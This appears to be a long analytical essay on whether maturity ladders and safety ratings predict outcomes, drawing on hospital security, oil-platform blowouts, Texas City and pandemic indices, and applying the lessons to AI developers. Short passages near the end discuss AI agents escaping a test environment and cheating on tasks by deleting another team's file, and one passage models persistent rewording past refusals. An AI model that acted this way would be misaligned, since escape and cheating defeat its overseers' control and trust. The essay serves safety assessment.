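A company can have a security control on paper and get little protection from it. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) calls this symbolic adoption and compares it to a burglar-alarm sticker on a house with no alarm. One of its examples is a weak, outdated form of wireless encryption. A hospital that used it could truthfully tell an assessor that its network was encrypted.

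Angst and colleagues studied more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. Across the whole sample, hospitals with more security technologies had more breaches. A statistical model then sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their risk changed over time. In one group, the risk stayed roughly flat after 2006. In the other, which Angst and colleagues call symbolic adopters, it rose steeply, and it rose faster at hospitals with more security technologies.

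The data don't fully support that label, because the team never observed whether staff used the technologies. It inferred symbolic adoption from the same breaches that symbolic adoption was supposed to explain. The team did correctly predict most of the traits of the second group, which tended to be smaller, older and run for profit. But small hospitals may simply have had less money and fewer specialists. More technology wasn't associated with significantly fewer breaches in either group.

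Reverse causation could also explain part of the result, if hospitals bought technology after a breach. Gandal and colleagues cite a study by Kwon and Johnson in which hospitals that invested before a breach were less likely to suffer one later. Symbolic adoption is still a plausible danger wherever customers or regulators reward a high level, as the bogus CMM certificates showed, but we can't tell from the hospital study how common it is.

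### NIST's tiers and the case for levels

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has four tiers, which run from Partial, where an organisation deals with risks informally as they arise, through Risk Informed and Repeatable to Adaptive, where it keeps improving. *Cybersecurity Framework FAQs Framework Components*, which NIST wrote for an earlier version of the framework, states that the tiers are "not intended to be maturity levels", although they look very much like them. It encourages an organisation to move up when doing so would reduce risk and be cost-effective. NIST's current guide (NIST, 2024) encourages moving up when risks or mandates require it.

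Leaders are supposed to choose a tier based on the threats they face, the law, their suppliers and their resources, and they can choose different tiers for different functions. A small accountancy firm might reasonably stay at tier 2 for most things, while a power company aims for tier 4. This approach ties the tier to the hazard, which avoids the mistake of treating the top tier as everyone's goal.

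This flexibility makes the tiers poor for comparing organisations. NIST lets each organisation rewrite the descriptions, so tier 3 at one company may not mean the same as tier 3 at another. That matters little for internal planning, but it would matter a great deal to a customer choosing a supplier, or for a scheme such as the US defence department's CMMC certification, which ties contracts to levels.

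Defenders of maturity levels can fairly say that the levels are mainly for internal planning. Directors can't check every laptop's settings, but they can compare the company's current level with the level it should reach and ask what closing the gap would cost. CYE's *Cybersecurity Maturity 2025* (2025) says that organisations use maturity assessments to prioritise investment. CYE sells such services, but NIST, which doesn't, recommends a similar comparison of current and target profiles.

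Many companies also have gaps so basic that almost any sensible list would help. In the product database that Hajizada and colleagues used, only 2% of company sites had security products for all five functions, though the database may miss some products. A board that used a ladder to find such gaps would probably spend its money well, even if the levels predicted breaches poorly.

This defence is convincing for a company starting from a low level. It weakens as the obvious gaps close, because the board must then choose between improvements whose value depends on what attackers are doing now. A budget aimed at tier 4 may pay for better documentation without addressing a new kind of telephone fraud. Boards can reduce this risk by also asking for the results of recent simulated attacks.

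### Protecting model weights and preventing misuse

Much of this evidence applies to protecting model weights, because AI developers store them on ordinary computers with ordinary log-ins. Installing updates promptly, using secure settings and covering every machine should therefore help. The calculation for Calder and Wray also applies, because a developer may keep copies of a model on its training machines, on servers that handle customer requests and with a cloud provider, and a thief needs only one. The developer should therefore judge its security by the least protected copy rather than the average.

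The size of the benefit probably doesn't carry over to AI developers. Many criminals will take money from any victim, so part of the protection seen in comparisons between firms may come from attackers moving on to easier targets. Someone who wants the weights of one particular model can't switch targets and may keep trying. A developer also can't recall a stolen model the way a company can restore its files from a backup after a ransomware attack. Rehearsing the response to a breach would still help a developer notice a theft in progress, but it would help much less after the weights had been stolen.

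The cybersecurity evidence applies less directly to misuse, because the attacker may be a paying customer with a valid account. Two-factor authentication doesn't stop a customer from asking for help with a weapon, so the developer relies on other safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and watching for suspicious accounts.

Persistence matters here even more than in ordinary security, since rewording a request takes almost no effort. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests, and each new wording has an independent 1% chance of getting through. Someone who can try 200 wordings has an 87% chance of success. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, and the person can't easily open another, the chance falls to about 10%. An assessor who scored refusals and account monitoring separately and then averaged the scores would miss how much each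 depends on the other.

Counts of misuse will mislead in the same way as counts of breaches, because a developer that searches its records will find more misuse than one that doesn't. Independent testers could make a fairer comparison by attacking every developer's safeguards in the same way, as Naik and colleagues propose for agents, but they would have to switch to new methods whenever the old ones stopped working.

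## Readiness ratings before rare disasters: safety culture and pandemics

Software teams log thousands of defects, and attackers probe most companies constantly, so researchers can compare ratings with results. An oil platform, however, may run for thirty years without a blowout. Nearly every rating of its safety culture will be followed by a year without a disaster, so the ratings can look accurate for decades whether or not they predict disasters.

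### Few checks against accidents

Goncalves Filho and Waterson found 41 publications on maturity ladders for safety culture in a search covering January 2000 to January 2017. Of these, 33 mainly aimed to build or adapt a ladder, four applied one, two set out to validate one, and two tested reliability, meaning whether a ladder gives consistent results. Some of the 33 also ran their own checks, as the table shows.

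| Check | What it examines | Publications (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether the results are consistent | 11 |
| Content and face validity | Whether the ladder agrees with other measures of safety, such as a staff survey, and whether employees recognise their workplace in it | 14 |
| Convergent validity | Whether parts that should be related are related | 4 |
| Discriminant validity | Whether parts that should be unrelated are unrelated | 2 |
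| No evidence of either reliability or validity | | 18 |

A ladder could pass every check in this table and still be useless for forecasting accidents, because none of the checks tests predictive validity. Goncalves Filho and Waterson recommend comparing ratings with data on safety outcomes.

The newer literature is not much better. In *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, Curti, Gallo and colleagues found 17 more studies from 2021 to early 2024. Twelve presented new or adapted ladders, of which five had been tested for reliability and only two had been validated. A ladder for the Polish energy industry includes injuries and fatal accidents among its dimensions, so using it to predict accidents would partly mean predicting them from accidents already recorded. Bitsight's security ratings have the same problem with breaches.

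It is also unclear whether companies can climb these ladders. In a 2006 lecture, the safety scientist Andrew Hale said that researchers know "little or nothing about whether it is indeed possible to mount that scale". Hale added that they hadn't decided whether to push every company to the top or to be content if most got halfway, and called for studies that follow companies over many years. *Safety culture in a shipping company* (2017) is one of the few that cover a long enough period. It compares crews of one Norwegian shipowner in 2002 and 2015 using identical questionnaires. But two surveys 13 years apart can't show how often the culture improved or worsened in between.

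Ordinary safety questionnaires, which ask staff about their attitudes and perceptions without assigning levels, have a better record. Van Kampen, Van der Beek and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the statistical properties and underlying model structure of fifteen safety constructs*, summarise three reviews that compared such answers with accidents and injuries. Two of the reviews, covering 28 and 24 studies, found a small relationship, and the third found a modest one. This is evidence that workers' answers are related to whether they get hurt, but it comes largely from common workplace accidents, and a small relationship across many workplaces is a weak guide to any one of them.

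Questionnaires also vary greatly in quality. *A review and evaluation of safety culture and safety climate measurement tools* (Vu and De Cieri, 2015) examined 206 of them and found only 18 that met its criteria for reliability and validity. A questionnaire could meet those criteria without being tested against later accidents, because one of several kinds of validation was enough. The review also excluded tools without an agree-or-disagree type of scale, which would rule out ladders like Hudson's, where staff choose between descriptions of a workplace.

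### Snorre Alpha: a good survey and then a blowout

Snorre Alpha is a floating oil platform in the Norwegian North Sea. In 2003, its workers took part in a safety culture survey, and the results were favourable. On 28 November 2004, the operator, Statoil, lost control of a well there.

The crew was working on a damaged well. Equinor (2005), then called Statoil, reported that pulling out an extra length of casing (the steel pipe that lines a well) created suction, which drew gas from the reservoir into the well. The gas escaped through a worn section of the outer casing, passed into the surrounding rock and came up through the seabed.

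According to Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), a cloud of gas engulfed the platform but did not ignite. Following procedure, the crew stopped production and shut down the main power, and helicopters took most people to nearby platforms. About 35 stayed behind and broke several safety regulations by restoring the power. They then mixed drilling mud and pumped it in until the well was under control.

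Statoil's own inquiry into the Snorre A blowout blamed inadequate planning, poor understanding of the risk and failure to follow the company's governing documents (Oil & Gas Journal, *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*). A longer analysis a year after the blowout found weaknesses in organisation, management, systems and work processes (Equinor, *Snorre A blowout causes analysed*, 2005).

In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout. The survey gave little reason to expect what the investigators found, and its description of the platform differed so much from theirs that Antonsen doubted whether such surveys can forecast accidents.

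There are at least three explanations. First, workers may have described the platform too kindly, or the questionnaire may have missed how they planned difficult well operations. Second, the culture may have changed after the survey. Equinor Industriminne, a history of the company, records that Norsk Hydro took over the field in January 2000 and Statoil took over three years later. The survey came in Statoil's first year as operator, and the blowout in its second. Third, the investigators knew about the blowout. People who look for faults after a near-disaster will find some, and they might have found many of the same faults on platforms where nothing went wrong.

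The people who turned the power back on probably saved the platform, but they would score poorly on a questionnaire that rewards following the rules.

### Can a safety culture relapse?

If the culture on Snorre Alpha did change in a year, it may have slid back in the way Hudson describes. Goncalves Filho and Waterson treat such relapses as an objection to ladders in general. They argue that a ladder implies steady progress, whereas employees' beliefs about safety can strengthen or weaken over short periods as workloads, budgets and policies change. Even if only one site in ten slips a level each year without anyone noticing, about 27% of ratings will be too high after three years.

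Statoil's later history fits this objection but doesn't prove it. After the 2004 blowout on Snorre Alpha, the company ran a long improvement programme. In May 2010 it had another serious well incident, on the Gullfaks C platform, and the regulator ordered follow-up studies. Researchers at IRIS, a Norwegian institute, investigated why the measures taken after Snorre Alpha had not had the desired effect. A third incident followed in 2016, on a rig at the Troll field. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Statoil Troll Songa Endurance investigation of well control incident* concluded that the breaches largely matched those from 2004 and 2010.

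The regulator wrote that important improvements seemed to have had too little effect in parts of the business, which suggests that some crews may never have changed. People could also have learned the lessons and then forgotten them. A company can deal with that kind of relapse by repeating its maturity assessment more often. If the improvements never reached some crews, however, repeated assessments at head office will keep producing the same wrong rating.

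### A rating made a few weeks before an accident

A more recent case largely removes the problem of timing. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron in September 2013, using a five-level ladder derived from Hudson's, and reported the case in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (2022). In October 2013, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post.

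The helicopter was returning from a training mission. The crew judged its parking spot too small, because the rotor might hit another helicopter, and decided to park on the other side. The marshaller guiding them left in irritation, and they carried on without help. They struck the post during a 270-degree turn.

For each of 28 topics, the survey had given people five descriptions of a workplace, one for each level and in random order, and asked them to choose the closest. The table compares some of the most common answers with what the accident investigators found.

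| Topic | Most common answer in the survey | Finding after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing mistakes | It is standard practice, with no shame in it (50%) | The co-pilot saw the post and did not mention it |
| Watching colleagues for stress or fatigue | It is a regular part of the job (73%) | The crew was distracted, and the marshaller had annoyed the co-pilot |
| Safety and the mission | Safety is part of every aspect of the job (52%) | Nobody had recorded the risks of the parking area in writing |
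| Learning from reports | Nothing changes after a safety report (39%) | A helicopter had hit a container in a similar accident three years earlier |

In the first three rows, the squadron chose the top level, but investigators found weaknesses. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the survey inversely predicted the outcome, because traits rated as mature were among the causes.

That goes too far, because the most common survey answer in the fourth row was at the bottom level, and the earlier accident suggests that it was right. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues also acknowledge that the co-pilot may have said nothing because the post seemed far enough away, not because the crew lacked openness. They had to convert the investigators' findings into levels themselves. Of the six findings they used to rate rule-breaking, four describe what the rules required, and only two describe something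 the crew did.

Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members answered, and they were describing themselves. The more careful members may have been more likely to reply.

In the survey, 87% chose the top level for freedom to make safety decisions, and the investigators also described a crew that used its own judgement throughout. So the survey measured this trait correctly, but the ladder's assumption that more freedom makes a squadron safer was doubtful. The crew used its freedom well when it refused a cramped parking spot, and badly when it taxied on without a marshaller.

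### Texas City: fewer injuries and then an explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a unit had filled a 52-metre tower with liquid almost to the top, when the level should have been about two metres. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while it was rising. The liquid overflowed into an old drum with a stack that opened straight into the air, and a cloud of fuel vapour spread across the ground and ignited. The people who died were working in or near contractors' trailers, which BP had placed close to the unit.

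The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that the refinery's personal-injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history. A separate panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker examined BP's five American refineries. It concluded, also in 2007, that the company had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls, cuts and strains. A company can reduce these with handrails, gloves and reminders to walk carefully, but those measures don't repair a gauge or replace an unsafe drum. Even the three deaths at the refinery in 2004 had little effect on the rate, because a death and a sprained wrist each count as one case.

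The refinery had better warnings. The Chemical Safety Board counted eight serious releases of flammable material through the same drum and stack in the decade before the explosion. In late 2004, the refinery's manager hired consultants to assess its safety culture. They interviewed more than a hundred people, surveyed about a thousand, and reported in January 2005 that many workers feared a catastrophic accident.

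At Texas City, unlike at Snorre Alpha, the culture assessment was alarming and correct, and the misleading figure was the injury rate. The assessment still did not prevent the disaster, because BP had only two months to act on it and much of the equipment had needed attention for years.

### Why small accidents are a poor guide to large ones

BP's mistake is easy to repeat because a disaster can become much more likely and still not happen for years. A hypothetical refinery has 40 minor injuries a year. It buys better boots, and the injuries fall to 20. To pay for the boots, it postpones repairs to its gauges, which raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

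| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries per year | 40 | 20 |
| Chance of an explosion per year | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance of ten years without an explosion | 99% | 90% |
| Average deaths per year, if an explosion kills 15 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

Marden's managers will see the improvement within a year. They probably won't see the tenfold increase in explosion risk even within a decade, because 90% of refineries in Marden's position would go ten years without an explosion. It would take about 3,000 refinery-years without an explosion to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000.

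Indicators of major-accident risk can also improve while safety culture and injury rates get worse. *RNNP*, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's regular study of risk in the country's oil and gas industry, recorded this pattern in 2017, with lower ratings of safety culture and more serious injuries. The workers may have noticed a danger that the indicators did not capture. In follow-up interviews, more employees were uneasy about whether recent changes had made the work riskier. Whether or not they had, anyone who used the survey or the injuries to predict that year's major-accident indicators would have got the direction wrong.

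Small events are still useful warnings of a large one when they share its cause. At Texas City, each earlier release through the drum followed part of the same sequence as the explosion, while a sprained wrist in the car park had nothing to do with it. Before a disaster, however, it is hard to tell which small events share its cause.

### What a few chosen cases can't show

Researchers studied Snorre Alpha and the Dutch squadron because something had gone wrong there. Cases chosen in this way can make a fairly good rating look worthless. Take 1,000 invented platforms with these ratings:

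| Rating | Platforms | Chance of a blowout | Blowouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| Poor | 200 | 4% | 8 |

The rating does help predict blowouts, since a poorly rated platform is four times as likely to have one as a well-rated platform. Yet eight of the 16 blowouts happen on well-rated platforms, and a researcher who visited any of those eight would have a story much like Antonsen's. Nobody writes case studies about the 792 well-rated platforms that had no blowout, but the researcher would need to count them to calculate how often the rating fails.

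Cases like these disprove the claim that a high rating rules out an accident. They also show how a rating can go wrong, which a table of averages can't. But they can't establish that safety surveys are worthless, let alone that a good rating is a bad sign.

### COVID-19 as a test of preparedness scores

A pandemic comes closer to a fair test because it affects nearly every country at about the same time, regardless of rating. In October 2019, two months before the first known cases of COVID-19, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, international commitments, and political and other risks. The United States came first with 83.5, and the United Kingdom second.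 The average was 40.2.

Aitken and colleagues (2020) found in *Rethinking pandemic preparation* that countries with higher Index scores reported a greater burden of COVID-19, the opposite of what the scores were meant to predict. The United States went on to report more than a million deaths, while New Zealand, ranked 35th, had far fewer deaths per person.

Haider and colleagues, in a 2020 paper in *Epidemiology and Infection*, tested both the Index and the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation, which is closer to a maturity ladder because it rates each of a country's capacities on five levels. The two agreed well, with a correlation of 0.82, but neither was much use for predicting how quickly a country would detect its first case or how many people would die. The share of the population over 65 was a much better predictor of deaths.

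These comparisons have two serious flaws. Countries with good laboratories and death records report more of their deaths, so good preparation makes their figures look worse. Countries with high scores also tend to be rich and have older populations, and COVID-19 killed old people at a far higher rate. The table shows how much this can matter, using deaths per 100,000 people in two invented countries.

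| | Aldmark | Benvia |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness score | 75 | 35 |
| Share of population over 65 | 20% | 4% |
| Reported deaths | 200 | 30 |
| Actual deaths | 200 | 90 |
| Deaths expected from its age structure | 216 | 59 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.93 | 1.52 |

The expected figures assume that the disease kills 1,000 of every 100,000 people over 65 and 20 of every 100,000 others. Aldmark did nearly seven times worse than Benvia on reported deaths, but better after both corrections.

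In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (2023), Ledesma and colleagues compared countries' index scores with their excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that would normally occur. This measure includes deaths that nobody recorded as COVID-19. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number expected from its age structure and also adjusted for national income. After these adjustments, countries with higher scores had lower mortality.

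This is the best evidence in favour of the Index, but it depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Many poorer countries lack complete death records, so researchers estimate excess deaths with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues found the protective link with estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, but not with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. A model built on the assumption that more deaths go unreported where health care is poor could create part of the link by itself. Several of the paper's researchers also worked for the organisations behind the Index, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

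Index scores do not always track pandemic outcomes, even when researchers correct for age and under-reporting. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It estimated unreported infections and adjusted death rates for age, but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections.

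The studies that used raw reported deaths are therefore poor evidence that preparation was useless or harmful. The record is mixed, and one favourable model does not settle whether preparation helped, but a modest benefit seems to me more likely than none.

Even a firm answer would cover only one disease, because all 195 countries faced the same virus. That virus spared most children, so a country that did well against it might do badly against a strain of influenza that killed the young. The Index also mostly scores what a country has, such as laboratories and plans, but a government can ignore what its laboratories find.

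### Checking a ladder for AI without waiting for a disaster

There is much less data on AI developers than on oil platforms or countries. The AI Safety Index grades nine companies. Five years without a catastrophe at all nine would give 45 company-years of data, which is compatible with a yearly risk as high as 6.4% per company. A clean record also wouldn't show which companies were safer. If one developer had a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 20, there would still be a 77% chance that neither had a catastrophe in five years.

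Waiting longer would help less than it would for refineries, because the hazard keeps changing. Five safe years with models that could not help anyone build a weapon are hardly evidence about a model that can. If a catastrophe happened, people would examine the company involved closely, but they would face the same problems as with Snorre Alpha. They would have a single case, selected because it went wrong, and they would already know the outcome.

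Nobody can currently check whether a higher level on an AI maturity ladder means a lower chance of catastrophe, and more careful statistics won't fix that. But researchers can check whether the level predicts smaller events that share a cause with a catastrophe. For the theft of model weights, these might be intrusions that got past the first barrier. For misuse, they might be dangerous answers that reached a user despite the filters. For loss of control, the group of OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 is a better warning than many rude replies to customers.

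It is less clear whether the cheating that Gray Swan measures is related to more dangerous behaviour. An agent that deletes another team's file to finish its task may have the same fault as one that would cause a disaster to finish a larger task. Or the cheating may be more like a minor workplace injury, in that a developer could train it away without affecting the rarer and more dangerous behaviour. Until researchers know which, a falling cheating rate shows that agents cheat less, but it is only weak evidence that they are less likely to do anything worse.

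Counts of these smaller events rise with closer monitoring, as reported COVID-19 deaths do. A fair comparison would therefore need some equivalent of excess deaths, such as the tests with planted faults that Naik and colleagues propose for agents.

Planted faults would show whether a developer notices a problem, but not whether its managers would act on it. BP's managers, for example, had the consultants' report two months before the explosion. An assessor could instead examine past cases where a safety warning conflicted with a launch date, checking who raised the warning, how long managers took to respond, and whether they delayed the launch.

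## Stage-appropriate practices: may a beginner postpone the advanced ones?

A maturity ladder shows which practices a company should adopt next, which implies that it can postpone the rest. *Maturity Model* defends this by arguing that someone at level 2 gains much more from learning level 3 skills than level 4 skills. Its example is a bartender, who starts with a dozen basic drinks, goes on to a hundred recipes, and only then invents cocktails. The advice is sensible for bartending, where nobody gets hurt while the beginner learns, but an AI developer may have a dangerous model while it is still a beginner at everything else.

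### Three meanings of "too early"

People who call a practice premature may be making any of three claims:

- Dependence: the practice won't work until an earlier one is in place.
- Limited capacity: the organisation can absorb only a few changes at once, so it has to choose.
- No need: a beginner can safely do without the practice for now.

The CMM's designers make a good case that advanced practices depend on earlier ones. Suppose a company's projects normally have anywhere from 50 to 150 defects. It tries a new method, which is a level 5 practice, and the next project has 80. The company can't tell whether the method worked or the project was just an ordinary one until it has narrowed the normal range, which is level 4 work. In the *Capability Maturity Model* (1993), Paulk and colleagues warn that arguments about such changes can turn into "religious wars". The argument from limited capacity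 is simpler. El Emam and Goldenson quote Paulk's view that most software organisations can work on only a few improvements at a time.

Both claims can be true of a practice that a beginner badly needs. A new airline with one aircraft can't inspect its engines until it has trained mechanics and maintenance records, and its ten employees can't set up everything in a month. It still needs the inspections before its first flight, because it will be carrying passengers however inexperienced it is. It can pay another company to do them or delay flying. Similarly, a beginner that lacks the groundwork for a safeguard it needs should postpone the dangerous activity.

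Paulk and colleagues think beginners need some advanced practices. They often advise level 1 companies to set up a group to improve the software process, which is a feature of level 3. They also note that every level 1 company has to design and test its software, although the CMM doesn't discuss design and testing until level 3. Managers make a mistake when they treat the list for the next level as a complete list of what the company needs now.

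### A test from health psychology

Psychologists have had a similar argument about how people change their habits. According to some theories, people pass through a series of stages and need different help at each. *Initiatives to Motivate Change* describes the rival view, that the same information benefits people however ready they are to change. In 1998 Neil Weinstein, Alexander Rothman and Stephen Sutton proposed testing this by comparing help that matches a person's stage with help designed for a different stage. If the stages are real, the matched help should work better, because people at different stages face different obstacles.

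*The Precaution Adoption Process Model* (Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock, 2008) describes an experiment of this kind with 1,897 homeowners in Columbus, Ohio. Homes there have high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. A home test costs $10 to $50. Some homeowners were undecided about testing, and others had decided to test but hadn't done so yet.

The researchers made two five-minute videos. The one for the undecided group covered the local danger. The one for the group that had decided explained how to test and came with an order form. They randomly assigned people from both groups to get one video, both combined, or neither. The results about ten weeks later were as follows.

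| | Neither | Danger | How to test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided people who decided to test or ordered a test | 18.8% | 41.7% | 36.4% | 54.5% |
| Undecided people who ordered a test | 5.1% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| People who had already decided and ordered a test | 8.0% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 35.8% |

The danger video on its own moved many undecided people forward but made almost no difference to those who had already decided. This is good evidence that the two groups faced different obstacles, as a stage theory predicts.

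The home-testing experiment is poor evidence for withholding advanced help from beginners. The undecided homeowners were the beginners, and the order form was the advanced help. Those who got only the danger video, which was designed for their stage, ordered hardly any tests, while those who also got the how-to video ordered more than five times as many. The how-to video alone moved nearly as many undecided people forward as the danger video did, and with about 140 people in each group, the small difference could easily be due to chance.

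Weinstein and colleagues reply that the combined video took twice as long, and that people may stop paying attention to material they don't need. They also expect stages to matter more when a change is difficult, and ordering a radon test is easy. This is a reasonable point in favour of ladders, since reorganising a company is much harder than ordering a test.

### Harder changes: the smoking trials

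Researchers have tested stage-matching on smokers many times. Most use a five-stage theory in which a smoker first has no thought of quitting, then considers it, plans to quit within 30 days, stops, and finally stays off cigarettes for more than six months.

The review *Are stage-based interventions more effective than non-stage-based ones*, from Cochrane, a nonprofit that evaluates medical evidence, covers 41 trials with more than 33,000 smokers. Only four compared the same programme with and without stage-matching. Smokers who got matched counselling were as likely to quit as those who got the standard version (a ratio of 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.22). For self-help materials, the ratio was 0.93 (0.62 to 1.39). Both intervals are wide enough that stage-matching could still have a modest benefit or do modest harm.

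In the other trials, the comparison group got a different programme, ordinary care or just an assessment. Stage-based programmes often did better. In six of these trials, for example, smokers given stage-based self-help were 27% more likely to quit than smokers given other self-help. But the programmes could differ in many ways besides the matching, so we can't tell from these trials whether matching made the difference. An earlier review, *Systematic review of the effectiveness of stage based interventions* (2003), found results in favour of stage-based programmes in eight of 23 trials.

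Cochrane also concludes that the evidence doesn't justify giving advice on quitting only to smokers who seem ready for it, so helpers shouldn't hold the advice back from the others. This is close to the question of whether a beginner may postpone the advanced practices.

A supporter of stages could reply that researchers defined these stages badly. Sutton, in *Stages*, points out that a widely used questionnaire counts smokers as prepared only if they have tried to quit in the past year, so nobody can count as prepared for a first attempt. The six-month boundary before the last stage is also arbitrary. Better stages might have given better results. But the same doubt applies to maturity ladders, because their designers also set many of the boundaries by judgement, and a company can follow only the levels that exist.

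### No such trial on companies

Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on organisations. El Emam and Goldenson found no systematic evidence of the order in which successful software organisations adopt practices, and the Rasch study of software departments found a different order from the ladder's. Mettler and Ballester (2021), in *Maturity Models in Information Systems*, reviewed 129 articles, nearly all of which proposed or evaluated a maturity model. They still called for studies that follow organisations over time to find out what the models achieve. They also noted that several routes to maturity may be equally good.

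A trial would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could recruit 90 companies at level 1 and randomly assign them to three groups of 30. One group would get help with project planning (level 2), another would get help with peer review (level 3), and the third would get both. Two years later, the researchers would count severe defects and check which companies still reviewed their code.

If the CMM's order is right, many companies in the peer review group will have dropped the reviews at the first tight deadline. If the companies have kept the reviews and have fewer severe defects than the planning group, level 1 companies should start with peer review. The group assigned both practices would show whether beginners lose anything by adopting an advanced practice early. It would be hard to find 90 companies willing to let a random draw set their priorities for two years.

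### What software staff said about the order

There are surveys but no trials. For *After the Appraisal*, Goldenson and Herbsleb (1995) surveyed 138 people from 56 organisations, one to three years after a CMM assessment. Over 80% agreed that the CMM gave valuable guidance on the order in which to make improvements. Almost 40% thought it missed important areas, although only 10% thought the CMM or the assessment had led their own organisation to neglect something important.

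Most of these people had tried only one order, so they could say whether it was useful but not whether another would have been quicker. Goldenson and Herbsleb also worked for the Software Engineering Institute, which created the CMM.

Newer figures have the same weakness. The CMMI Institute is responsible for the CMM's successor. Its *CMMI Technical Report Performance Results 2026* (2026) uses data from more than 24,000 appraisals and says that organisations had achieved, or soon would achieve, 92% of their goals. All of them were using the model, so there is no comparison group.

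AlliedSignal, an aerospace manufacturer, reported that business needs often forced it to make improvements in a different order from the CMM's. Its sites still moved up a level every 12 to 14 months, faster than most. El Emam and Goldenson advise organisations to treat the prescribed order as a suggestion and to depart from it where that makes business sense.

The surveys are better evidence about capacity. Of Goldenson and Herbsleb's respondents, 77% said that improvement had taken longer than expected, 72% that it had often suffered from a lack of time and resources, 42% that crises and other events had overtaken it, and 26% that "nothing much has changed" since the assessment. These are percentages of people, and two or three colleagues may have been describing the same organisation. Almost three-quarters still thought the assessment had been well worth the money. In a much smaller follow-up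 of organisations assessed against ISO/IEC 15504, only four of 14 sponsors disagreed with the statement that nothing much had changed.

An organisation's capacity for change isn't fixed, though. All the respondents who reported marked success throughout their organisation also said that senior managers monitored the work. Three-quarters of those who reported little or no success complained of organisational politics, compared with barely a quarter of those who reported marked success. The same people answered both questions, so those pleased with the results may have described their managers more kindly. Still, a company can plausibly absorb more changes when its managers give staff the time to make them. A developer with a dangerous model should try giving staff that time before deciding that a safeguard has to wait.

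### How long the climb takes

The Software Engineering Institute's published figures cover the first two steps of the CMM, from level 1 to level 2 and from level 2 to level 3. The median time for organisations that completed each step was 25 months. The table adds two other sets of figures that El Emam and Goldenson report. In each set, the step from level 3 to level 4 is assumed to take as long as the step from level 2 to level 3.

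| Months taken | Level 1 to 2 | Level 2 to 3 | Level 3 to 4 (assumed) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software Engineering Institute medians | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Averages for a group of US organisations at level 3 | 23 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 58 |
| AlliedSignal's sites | 12–14 | 12–14 | 12–14 | 36–42 |

A typical climb from level 1 to level 4 would therefore take a little over six years, and a fast one at least three. These figures are too low, because they leave out organisations that got stuck. In Goldenson and Herbsleb's survey, 77% of respondents from organisations assessed at level 1 said their organisation was still there one to three years later.

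Frontier developers release models far more often than that. The OpenAI model in Gray Swan's tests of December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, was newer than any OpenAI model that the UK's AI Security Institute tested in July. If we guess from this that releases come about five months apart, a developer would release 15 models during a 75-month climb, and seven or eight even at AlliedSignal's pace. To get from level 1 to level 4 between releases, it would have to average less than two months per level.

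Companies would have to move up the levels more than ten times as fast to keep pace with the models. AI safeguards may take less time to adopt than the CMM's practices did, and an AI company may change faster than a defence contractor did in the 1990s. But there is no evidence in the software record that companies can speed up that much while working through the levels in order.

### A young company with a dangerous model

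Ansty, an invented developer, is a year old, has 50 employees and keeps few written procedures, so an assessor would put it at level 1. Its first model turns out to be very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in other people's software. The table lists some safeguards Ansty might want, with a rough judgement of what each one needs.

| Safeguard | What has to come first | How soon Ansty could have it |
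|---|---|---|
| Physical security keys for every staff log-in | A list of accounts | Within days |
| Dangerous-capability tests by outside specialists | A contract, and access to the model | As soon as the testers are free |
| Access only for vetted customers, over the internet, with no downloads | A decision by the managers | At once |
| A filter for dangerous requests | Examples of what to block | A basic one at once, a well-adjusted one later |
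| Strict limits on who can copy the model's weights | A record of where every copy is | After a search of its machines |
| Alerts when a customer behaves unusually | Logs, and a period of normal use for comparison | After some weeks of use |
| Proof that a new filter has reduced misuse | Steady measurements of misuse | Probably after many months |
| Protection against a government's hackers | Specialist staff, isolated machines, repeated testing | Possibly years |

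Ansty could adopt or buy most of the first four almost immediately, though a ladder might put some of them near the top. AgentStripes, for example, reserves its highest level for releases with independent tests of their safety behaviours. That is reasonable for a rating, because independent evidence deserves the most trust, but Ansty would be wrong to postpone such tests on that basis. It has no experienced testers of its own, so it needs outside ones more than an established company does.

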